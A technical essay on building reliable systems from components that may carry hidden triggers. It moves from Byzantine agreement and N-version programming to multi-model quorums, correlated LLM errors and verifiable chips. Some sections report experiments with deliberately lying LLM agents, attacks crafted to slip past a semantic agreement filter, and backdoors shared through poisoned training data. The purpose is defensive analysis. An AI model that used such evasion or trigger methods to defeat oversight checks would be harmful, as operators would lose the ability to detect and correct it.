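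With signatures, loyal lieutenants can agree on a commander's order no matter how many traitors there are. If the members then decide by majority, they still need an honest majority, which means 2f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors. This saving depends on messages arriving by a known deadline. If messages can be late by an unknown amount, a member can't tell a silent liar from a slow honest member, and the quorum calculation applies again.

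The signatures also have to be strong enough for the kind of fault expected. For random malfunctions, Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying a message M by a secret odd number K and keeping the remainder modulo P, a power of two. If P is 2⁶⁴, a malfunctioning computer would produce the right signature by chance about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ attempts. But anyone who sees one signed odd message can work out K. For example, if P is 16 and the message 3 has the signature 15, K must be 5. Lamport regrets that engineers rule out signed algorithms as too expensive when such simple signatures would do. These signatures are adequate for faults caused by corrosion or stray particles, but guarding against a component built to lie requires real cryptography.

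A trusted voter is simpler still. It sends every replica the same input, collects one answer from each and outputs the majority. The replicas don't need to establish what the others received, so 2f + 1 of them are enough, because at least f + 1 correct answers outvote at most f wrong ones. The median filter in the emergency-braking example is such a voter. However, the system now depends on the voter, and a trigger hidden in it would defeat the system no matter how many replicas were honest.

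### A limit on how many components break their contracts

Byzantine agreement can be written as a contract that assumes at most f of the n members break their own contracts and guarantees that the others agree. It does not restrict which members break their contracts, when, or how. The proofs let these members do anything, including conspire, so they cover a member that behaves perfectly for ten years and then lies at the worst possible moment. Within the limit of f, the guarantee holds even if nobody has found what triggers the lie.

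The k-resilient controllers offer less protection than agreement protocols because they tolerate only k violations, and a single sensor can always commit one more. Agreement protocols limit the number of lying members instead, so one member counts only once no matter how often it lies.

The choice of f still needs a justification, which tests can't provide because a member with a hidden trigger passes them. Copies of one product may all contain the same trigger, which would take the number of faulty members from zero to n at once. Among AI agents, that number can also grow during operation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised agent can spread malicious instructions to others that trust it, until the whole network is compromised.

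### Members that cheat only when it pays

The limit is also hard to justify when members belong to different owners. For instance, in a service where people store backups on each other's computers, most participants might quietly delete other people's files to save disk space. If seven of ten would do so, a protocol that tolerates three liars offers no guarantee.

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) divides members into three kinds. Byzantine members may do anything, altruistic members follow the protocol even when it is against their interest, and rational members deviate only if they gain by it. The designer has to make following the protocol the choice that benefits rational members most, for example by excluding a participant that can't produce a file it agreed to store. The seven members who would otherwise cheat then comply out of self-interest,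 and only the Byzantine members count towards the limit.

Like synthesis against components that have goals, a protocol that relies on incentives works only if the designer knows the members' goals. The incentives do not affect a component with a hidden trigger, so the designer has to count it as Byzantine.

### Identifying the liars afterwards

Signed votes can show who lied, which agreement alone does not. Pease and colleagues note that their algorithm need not reveal the liars. Suppose more than f of 3f + 1 members lie, and honest members commit to two different values in the same round. Each value has 2f + 1 signed votes, so at least f + 1 members signed both, which is at least four in a group of ten. Honest members never sign both, so the votes identify those members as liars. The operator gets this evidence only after the damage is done, but can then remove those members and sue their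 suppliers.

Contradictory votes are only one kind of violation. *PeerReview* (2007), by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, detects other kinds by having every computer keep a tamper-evident log of its messages. Other computers replay the log through a correct copy of the software and compare the messages it produces with those in the log. Any mismatch is evidence of a fault.

The replay works only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that two honest copies of one AI model may give different outputs because of random seeds, arithmetic rounding or random sampling. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that either copy lied.

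### Putting several AI models in place of one

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose applying these protocols to AI. Instead of trying to make one model trustworthy, an operator would run at least 3f + 1 models on the same input and act only on an output that a quorum accepts. They suggest Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, a protocol from 1999 in which a leader proposes an output and the other members confirm to one another that they have all seen the same proposal before they commit to it. If the leader fails, the members replace it. deVadoss and Artzt also recommend models with different designs, training data and suppliers. Tolerating one lying model takes at least four times the computing, plus the time for the messages. They report no experiments.

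If one of five models may lie, four must approve an action to rule out conflicting decisions. The suggested threshold of three or four is too loose, because two groups of three may have only the liar in common. Models A and B and the liar could approve "brake" while C and D and the liar approve "continue".

A larger difficulty is that the models can agree on something harmful. In an example from deVadoss and Artzt, four of a car's five models judge an object on the road to be a plastic bag, the fifth judges it to be a person, and the car drives on. The car would do the same if the fifth model were right. They acknowledge that models with the same flawed objective could also consistently agree on a bad decision. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives a starker case, in which a consensus protocol correctly copies to every computer a command that deletes the only usable backup.

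Honest models may also disagree when nothing is wrong. Classical protocols assume that correct members give identical outputs, but two AI agents repairing the same database may choose different actions that are both safe, according to *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026). deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing the outputs to a few options, such as "brake" or "continue". This makes votes easy to count but discards the reasons behind them.

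Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tried to certify the reasons as well. The models give a verdict on a claim and explain it in free text. Software turns each explanation into a direction in a many-dimensional space, where similar texts point in similar directions, and accepts explanations within 0.65 radians of a central direction. Honest explanations were too varied for this. One in ten lay more than 0.99 radians from the honest centre, while explanations that kept the right verdict but corrupted the reasoning typically lay only 0.58 to 0.85 radians away. Of the attacks designed to evade the filter, 90% fell within the permitted radius. A stricter output format reduced the spread of honest answers twentyfold without moving the attacks closer to the centre, so the format mattered more than the protocol.

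They also found a flaw in their own protocol that lets liars determine the verdict. Suppose that eight honest models split five to three for "insufficient evidence" and two liars vote "support". This ties the vote at five each, and the published tie-break rule favours "support". The three honest explanations and the two false ones then form a group large enough for a certificate, so the protocol certifies the verdict that most honest models rejected. Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixes the flaw, but the protocol then reaches slightly fewer decisions.

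### Can language models reach agreement at all?

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of language models a very easy task. Each model starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group must settle on one of the starting numbers. No model has a reason to prefer any particular number. In each round, every model proposes a number with a short justification and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement is valid if all honest models hold the same number and an honest model started with it.

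In 600 runs without any liars, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement:

| Condition | Runs with valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (14 billion parameters) | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) | 15.8% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt mentions possible liars | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt doesn't mention liars | 75.4% |

The researchers then added one to four liars to eight honest copies of the larger model, with 25 runs for each setting. Even with one liar, the rate of valid agreement fell sharply. The groups mostly ran out of rounds and rarely settled on an invalid result. These liars were weaker than Byzantine members, because the simulation made them send the same message to everyone.

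In theory, eight honest members can tolerate up to three liars, since tolerating three takes 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 members and the group would have 11. Only the setting with four liars exceeds the limit, because it needs 13 members and has 12. The theorem assumes that honest members carry out a suitable algorithm. A model instructed to cooperate has honest aims but carries out no particular algorithm, so by the theorem's standard all the members were faulty, and the failures don't contradict it. The models were also small, and the difference in performance between the two sizes suggests that current models would do better.

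Agreement improves a great deal when ordinary software carries out part of the algorithm. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Before each model saw the other proposals, software removed the f highest and f lowest, where f is the number of liars it was set to handle. If there are at most f liars, every remaining number is within the range of the honest ones, because a liar's number can remain only if at least one honest number was removed on each side of it. Agreement rose to about 100%, and in one set of ten runs with two liars it had been 10% without the software. It also reached 100% when the software was set for six liars and there were only four, two or none, so the operator needs to know only an upper limit on the number of liars.

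The filter kept working even with more liars than the theory permits. Above that limit, some strategy can defeat the group, but these liars did not use one. Nobody told them about the filter, and their prompts told them to push towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes numbers. Anand and Pappas note that a liar could evade it by proposing numbers inside the honest range.

### Six malicious members out of seven

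One result seems to contradict all of this. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report perfect accuracy in groups where six of seven members were malicious, far above the classical limit of fewer than one third. Their experiment measured something else:

| | Berdoz and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious" members | models with instructions to prevent agreement | weaker models that answer as well as they can |
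| Task | settle on any honest starting number | answer 10 hand-picked questions per dataset |
| Success | all honest models hold the same valid number | the answers are correct |

Zheng and colleagues chose questions that separate strong models from weak ones. In the best-performing version, a detector estimates each model's confidence from its internal activations. Models adopt the answers of more confident neighbours, and the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. When all seven models could communicate with each other, the number with the right answer rose from one to seven. The method had found the one capable model in the group, but none of the other six was trying to mislead it.

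Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, retested the method with members that gave wrong answers and falsely reported full confidence. In one test, four honest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and three such liars worked on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. Before the discussion, all four honest models answered every problem correctly. After it, the share of problems that a majority of them answered correctly was only 10%. In Lee and colleagues' own method, each model scores the others' answers itself and discards up to three of the lowest-scoring ones. With that method, the share was 93.3%.

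A trusted voter that counted the seven original answers would have been right every time, by at least four votes to three. With three liars (f = 3), seven is exactly 2f + 1. Unlike a count of independent answers, the discussion gave the liars a chance to change honest members' answers.

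## Redundant components that fail together

A voter that takes the majority of 2f + 1 answers is right as long as no more than f components are wrong at the same moment. Engineers usually justify that limit with probabilities. Suppose that three replicas each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, at least two of them fail on the same input with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

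or about 0.03%, so voting cuts the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty. If all three fail on the same inputs, the majority fails on 1% of them and the two extra replicas achieve nothing. If all three carry one trigger that an adversary can supply, the failure rate is whatever the adversary chooses.

Identical copies of a program share every bug. N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the 1970s, tries to avoid this by having several teams write the same program separately from one specification. All the versions run on each input, and a voter takes the majority output. The promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

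### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption statistically. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared each version's 241 outputs per input with those of a trusted reference program.

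Six of the versions never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

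Students at different universities made the same mistakes. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by computing the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program had to use.

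Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the experiment used casual methods and too little testing. They pointed to a study at UCLA, their own university, that found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six versions before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Unrelated mistakes in different parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input. They added that a NASA group, which included one of the critics, had since reached the same conclusion as theirs with 20 other programs, written by a method close to UCLA's. The reply gives only one side's account, but the NASA result is hard to blame on careless methods.

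Voting made the program more reliable in the experiment, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. On average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs per million and a majority of three on about 40, an improvement of some 17 times. With independent failures, the majority would have failed on about one input per million, an improvement of several hundred times.

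### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why separate development doesn't produce independent failures. Imagine all the programmers who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version fails on input x. For two versions chosen at random, the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, the probability that both fail is

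E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure rate of a single version. Independence would give p² alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never meet. When one version fails, that is evidence that the input is a hard one, and hard inputs are where the other version is likely to fail too.

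The effect on a vote can be large. In each row of this table a single version fails on 1% of inputs on average, and no version ever fails on the inputs outside the hard share:

| Share of inputs that are hard | Share of versions that fail on a hard input | Failure rate of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.52% |
| 2% | 50% | 1.00% |
| 1.25% | 80% | 1.12% |
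| 1% | 100% | 1.00% |

When more than half of the versions fail on an input, voting does harm because the wrong versions outvote the right ones. Adding versions only brings the system's failure rate closer to the frequency of such inputs. Even when inputs are less difficult than this, a system needs more versions than the independence formula gives. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, single versions fail on two in 10,000 inputs and the system must fail on fewer than one in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model the system needs seventeen.

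If all versions share a trigger, they all fail on that input, so θ(x) = 1. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive with fixed frequencies, so their model gives the trigger little weight if it is rare in ordinary use, even though an adversary can make it more frequent.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

N-version programming used to be rare because separate versions were expensive to write, but AI coding agents have made them cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models, each writing in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests.

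Two or more of the remaining versions failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of faulty versions from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

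Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single versions to 131 for trios. The worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single version. Most of the improvement came from outvoting the rare bad version. At the 95th percentile, the count fell only from 429 to 419.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on 224 programming problems with twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the rate of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five, voting gave 24% of the gain expected from independence. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. The programs most often failed together on edge cases, such as the largest permitted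 input, where an independent check would have been most useful.

### Wrong answers that models share

Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

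Some of this agreement comes from shared origins that a buyer cannot see. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and a model from the company Writer that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. They also found that more accurate models shared more errors. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways on code, so whether better models share more errors may depend on the task.

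Many companies use one model to check another, and choose a checker from a different family in the hope that it has different blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

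p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With one method of reading the verdicts from the models' activations, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, that share rose slightly. About half of the share came from the first term, which depends on how often each model is wrong and not on whether the models are related, so choosing a more accurate checker can help more than choosing a less closely related one.

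Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They give both models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the models' text outputs, this exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. The check misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is how a competently designed payload would behave.

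### Two instances of one model

Contracts for AI agents often come with a probability, and the usual way to combine them is to multiply. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the independence assumption behind this step on 18,000 missions. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit. One agent worked on each mission and handed its result to a second, and ordinary code decided whether each had kept its contract. The first agent always ran the model Mistral Small 24B. The second ran one of three models, for 6,000 missions each:

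| Second agent's model | Second agent failed | Both failed | Both failed, as a share of missions on which either failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same model | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.5% | 107 |

The first agent failed on about 39% of missions. Two instances of the same model both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. The odds ratio divides the odds that the second agent fails after the first has failed by the odds that it fails after the first has succeeded, so independence would give a ratio of 1. Unlike the 90.0% figure, the ratio does not necessarily change when one agent fails more often.

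Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between the two agents' failures. Changing the vendor as well brought no significant further reduction, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted one. In one of two additional arrangements of agents, the odds ratio fell a little further, but the overlap did not. They tried only one model from each vendor, so the result is weak evidence about vendors in general. The replacements also differed from the original model in ability, which affects how often both agents fail together. Ministral's failures were less tied to the first agent's, but the two agents failed together slightly more often because Ministral failed so much more often overall.

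In a handoff, a mistake by the first agent can spoil the second agent's input, which would make both fail even if they had no weakness in common. But agents also tended to fail together when they worked separately. Among three workers that never saw each other's output, two instances of the same model both failed on about 83% of the missions on which either did. The main models were small and failed often. With the much stronger Grok 4.5 as the first agent, the overlap was only 29%, but there were still 33 joint failures, compared with about two expected if the agents had failed independently.

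Correlated failures help when both agents must succeed, because the failures fall on fewer missions. The two instances of one model both succeeded on 59.7% of missions, compared with the 38.1% expected if their failures were independent. But if one agent is there to cover for the other, the same correlation removes most of the backup's value.

### Bounds that need no independence

An engineer can drop the assumption altogether. If m components succeed with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, then however their failures are related, all of them succeed with probability at least

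max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)).

In the worst case, no two components fail on the same mission, so their failure rates add up. The emergency-braking argument used the resulting bound for two components. For four components that each work on 75% of missions, the bound is 3 − 3 = 0, because each could fail on a different quarter of the missions, so that every mission has a failure. The bound is also zero if they work less often. Multiplying the four rates would give 32%, but that number is justified only if the components fail independently.

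Without knowing how replicas' failures combine, we also can't rule out that a majority vote is worse than using one replica. If three replicas each fail on 1% of inputs, their failure rates total 3%. A majority is wrong only when at least two replicas fail on the same input, so it can be wrong on as many as 1.5% of inputs. This happens if each of the three possible pairs fails together on a separate 0.5% of inputs.

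Measuring how components behave together can narrow the range. Suppose three components each succeed on 60% of missions, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The bound above gives zero for these components. The first component succeeds while the second fails on 60 − 46.5 = 13.5% of missions, and it succeeds while the third fails on 13.5% as well. Even if these two sets of missions never overlap, all three components succeed on at least 60 − 13.5 − 13.5 = 33% of missions.

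Bhardwaj and colleagues do this in general with a linear program, which finds the smallest or largest value of a quantity under linear constraints. A mission with m components has 2ᵐ possible outcomes, from "all succeed" to "all fail", and the unknowns are the probabilities of these outcomes. These probabilities must add up to 1 and match every measured rate, whether for single components, pairs or larger groups. The program finds the smallest probability of "all succeed" that meets these constraints. To allow for limited data, it lets each rate vary within a confidence interval around its measured value.

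In a test with four instances of one model and 717 missions, the linear program certified a success probability of at least 24.6% from the rates for single instances and pairs. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this bound to 41.2%. All four instances succeeded on 53.3% of the missions, and counting those missions directly would have given a lower bound of about 50%. The linear program is therefore useful mainly when engineers have run the components together in smaller groups but not all at once. It suits small systems because the number of unknowns doubles with each added component.

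A common alternative is to fit a standard model of correlation and calculate reliability from it. Bhardwaj and colleagues show how this can fail by comparing two three-component systems with the same success rates for each component and each pair. All three components succeed together on 39.2% of missions in the first system and 33.0% in the second. The fitted model assumed the first rate. When it was applied to the second system, its lower bound should have been correct in 95% of trials. It was correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions and 1% of trials with 2,000, because the additional data made the bound more precise around the wrong value.

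### What ordinary missions cannot show

The linear program's guarantee holds however failures are related, provided the measured missions are drawn from the same distribution as those in service. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each certificate to one distribution of missions, one set of model versions and one arrangement of agents.

An adversary who sends a trigger changes the distribution. If both agents had shared a trigger that appeared in none of the 18,000 missions, the overlap, the odds ratio and the certified bound would have been the same. Low correlation would not have ruled out such a trigger either, because two models may make unrelated mistakes on refunds and still have learned the same backdoor from one poisoned web page.

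Even without an adversary, testing cannot practically show that a failure rate is very low. American aviation rules in practice require critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule for clean tests, showing this directly for a pair of programs would take three billion hours without a joint failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers could instead measure each program's higher failure rate and multiply the two, but only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

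### What real diversity would require

The Eckhardt and Lee model also gives a reason to build redundant components by different methods. If two methods have difficulties θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) on input x, the probability that both components fail is the average of θ_A(x)θ_B(x) over all inputs. This can be lower than independence predicts if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. The tank's float valve and electronic sensor come close to this, since a stuck hinge and a faulty line of code have little in common.

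To withstand deliberate violations, the components must also have no common source through which one party could influence too many of them. Language models from different companies may have learned from the same web pages or from another model's outputs, and may rely on the same tools once deployed. An operator worried about one bad source can ensure that no source supplies more than f of the members. A group of four that must tolerate one liar would then need four separate sources of training data as well as four suppliers. The Google and Writer models show that a buyer cannot check this from company names, so suppliers would have to disclose where their models and data came from.

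Knight and Leveson recommended looking for common causes directly. Hardware engineers work out which single events could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them, rather than expecting separately made designs to differ by luck. For software and AI models, the specification is one such common cause, since every version inherits its errors.

A system needs less diversity if it has a safe state to fall back on. Swedish railways ran two separately written signalling programs and switched the signals to red whenever the two disagreed. Both programs must fail in the same way at the same moment to cause a false green, so one program without the trigger is enough to prevent it. A majority vote among three programs needs two without the trigger. In the Swedish design, however, either program alone can stop the trains.

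## Chips that prove each answer correct

A redundant design is safe only if enough of its components lack the trigger. An engineer can avoid relying on this by using one suspect component and requiring it to prove each answer, provided that checking a proof takes much less work than computing the answer. Because every answer is checked, the engineer doesn't need to know whether the component has a trigger.

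### Checking a product without repeating it

Suppose an untrusted chip multiplies two matrices, A and B, each a table of numbers with n rows and n columns, and returns the table C. The schoolbook method of computing the product takes n³ multiplications, but Freivalds' algorithm checks C with 3n². The user tosses a coin n times to get a list r of zeros and ones, then compares A(Br) with Cr. This involves multiplying a matrix by a list three times, with n² multiplications each time. If C is correct, the two results always match.

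For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the chip returns 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the user rejects the answer. With r = (1, 0), both products are (19, 43), so the user misses the error. The same happens whenever the second entry of r is 0, which is half the time.

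Let D = AB − C. If the answer C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is that nonzero entry times rⱼ, plus terms that don't involve rⱼ. For any outcome of the other coin tosses, at most one of the two values of rⱼ makes this sum zero, so one trial misses the error with probability at most one half. Thirty independent trials all miss it with probability at most 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. For n = 10,000, thirty trials take 9 billion multiplications, less than 1% of the trillion that the schoolbook method needs.

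Drawing r from a larger range makes it unnecessary to repeat the test. If all arithmetic is modulo a prime p and each entry of r is a random number from 0 to p − 1, at most one of the p values hides the error, so a single trial misses it with probability at most 1/p.

This probability comes from the user's own coin tosses, so it holds for each product separately, including one that contains a trigger, whereas the bound from random tests is an average over inputs. Unlike self-correction, the check doesn't need a component that is right on most inputs, but it can only detect a wrong answer, not correct it.

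The chip must return C before it receives r. If it already had r = (1, 1), it could return the wrong values 42 and 51 in the bottom row, which add up to the expected 93.

### A slow trusted chip that checks a fast one

Interactive proofs extend this idea from matrix products to longer computations. A checker sends a prover random queries about its work and accepts the answer only if the replies are consistent. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to chips from a foundry that the buyer doesn't trust. In its system, Zebra, a fast chip from an advanced foundry computes each result and proves that it is correct to a slow chip from an older foundry that the buyer does trust. The buyer therefore doesn't have to inspect the fast chip for alterations.

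Zebra is worthwhile only if its two chips together use fewer resources than the slow chip would need to run the whole computation itself. In the systems that existed in 2016, proving a result took at least 100,000 times as much work as computing it, and usually more than 10 million times. But the gap between foundries can be just as large. By the usual scaling rules, a circuit's area shrinks with the square of the size of its smallest feature, and its energy use with the cube. Going from 350 nm to 7 nm, a factor of 50, therefore cuts area by a factor of 2,500 and energy by a factor of 125,000.

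Zebra requires the computation to be a layered arithmetic circuit. Each gate adds or multiplies two numbers modulo a prime p, both taken from the previous layer. Let d be the number of layers, G the number of gates per layer, y the list of outputs, and |F| = p the number of possible values.

### From a claim about one layer to a claim about the next

The checker can't recompute the outputs, because that would mean running the whole circuit. But it can turn the claim that the outputs are correct into a claim about the previous layer, and repeat this layer by layer until it reaches the inputs, which it knows.

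Each claim concerns a polynomial that encodes all the values in a layer. If a layer has two gates with the values 5 and 8, its polynomial is 5 + 3t, which equals 5 at t = 0 and 8 at t = 1. A layer with 2¹⁵ gates needs 15 variables, one for each binary digit of a gate's number. With this encoding, an error in a single value changes the polynomial at almost every point. If the prover reports 5 and 9, the polynomial becomes 5 + 4t, which agrees with the correct one only at t = 0, so a checker that compared the two at a random point would almost certainly detect the error.

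The checker picks a random point and evaluates the polynomial for the reported outputs there. The prover then has to show that the correct polynomial has the same value at that point. That value is a sum over pairs of gates in the preceding layer, with far too many terms for the checker to add up, so the prover uses the sum-check protocol to prove the total.

For example, let g(s, t) = 1 + 2s + 3st, and add up its values where s and t are each 0 or 1. The correct total is 1 + 3 + 1 + 6 = 11, but the prover claims 12.

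1. The checker asks for the total over t as a formula in s. The correct formula is 2 + 7s, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, which would contradict the claim. The prover therefore sends a false formula, such as 2 + 8s, whose values add up to 12.
2. The checker draws s = 5 at random. The false formula gives 42, so the prover must now defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 42. The correct sum is 37.
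3. The prover sends another false formula, 11 + 20t, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 42. The checker draws t = 7 and gets 151.
4. The checker computes g(5, 7) itself, gets 116 and rejects.

Each lie forces the prover to tell another, unless a random draw lands where a false formula equals the correct one. In this example, that happens only at s = 0 or t = 0.

In Zebra the formulas are quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at most at two points. Each layer takes 2 log₂ G rounds, after which the checker needs the values of the preceding layer's polynomial at two points. The prover supplies them, along with the polynomial's values on the line through both points, and the checker picks a random point on that line. This leaves a single claim about the preceding layer, and the procedure repeats.

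A wrong answer can pass only if a false claim turns into a true one at some step. Adding up the chances gives the soundness error, the largest probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer:

(⌈log |y|⌉ + 5d log G) / |F|.

For 20 layers of 2¹⁵ gates, 2¹⁰ outputs and a field of about 2⁶¹ elements, the contributions are:

| Step | Chance of escape, in units of 1/\|F\| | In this example |
|---|---|---|
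| Comparing the outputs at a random point | log \|y\| | 10 |
| Sum-check rounds in all layers | d × 2 log G × 2 | 1,200 |
| Reducing two points to one in all layers | d × log G | 300 |
| Total | | 1,510 |

Dividing 1,510 by 2⁶¹ gives about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in 1.5 million billion.

### Why a trigger gains nothing

Wahby and colleagues stress that the bound holds whatever strategy the prover follows and however much computing power it has. The proof does not assume that the chip is usually right, that its errors are random or that it behaves as it did in tests. If a chip is built to give a wrong answer only once, on the most damaging input, the probability that the checker accepts that answer is at most 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the chip gave 10,000 wrong answers a second and the operator ignored every rejection, the checker would accept one at most about once in 5,000 years on average.

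The checker examines every answer, so the chip's maker cannot limit false answers to times when no one is checking. The maker can still choose when the chip misbehaves, but the checker will probably reject the answer.

The bound assumes that the checker's questions are random and that the chip can't predict them. To save storage, Zebra generates the questions from a short random seed, and it keeps other secret data encrypted on ordinary drives. So the complete system also relies on the chip being unable to break standard cryptography.

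### What the proofs cost

In the example, running the circuit directly takes about 655,000 gate operations. The checker's work during a run is proportional to the sum of d log G, which is 300 here, and the lengths of the input and output.

The checker also needs a summary of the circuit's wiring at the random points it will use, and computing that takes 12 to 15 times as many operations as running the circuit. In Zebra, a trusted party prepares these summaries in advance and reuses them for thousands of checkers. The operator receives them on a hard drive. At 10,000 runs per second and 10,000 bytes per run, a 10-terabyte drive holds enough summaries for about a day.

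Wahby and colleagues found that, not counting that preparation, Zebra outperforms the trusted chip alone if the untrusted technology is more than a decade ahead of the trusted technology and the computation involves tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. They tested two applications, with a trusted chip at 350 nm and an untrusted one at 7 nm. The figures come from simulated designs and a cost model, not manufactured chips.

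The first application was the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that is common in signal processing. Zebra roughly matched the trusted chip at 2¹⁰ points and was two to three times better for larger transforms, with a bigger advantage in energy than in chip area. At 2¹³ points, the slow checker used nearly 99% of the energy, even though the fast chip did most of the computation.

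The second was multiplication on an elliptic curve, a basic operation in cryptography. It consists of 255 small steps in sequence, so its circuit is deep and narrow, which is a poor fit for Zebra. The researchers cut the sequence into 51 runs of five steps and processed several hundred multiplications in parallel, all with the same multiplier. Zebra was then about twice as good as the trusted chip.

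Many ordinary programs don't fit at all, because comparisons, operations on single bits and memory lookups at computed addresses turn into very large arithmetic circuits. So does normal computer arithmetic, which uses fixed-width integers rather than numbers modulo a prime. The tank controller's rule, "shut the inlet if the reading is 90 or more", is a comparison, and a trusted chip can carry it out with far fewer resources than a proof would need. Even where Zebra needs fewer resources than the trusted chip, it needs orders of magnitude more than the untrusted chip would without proofs.

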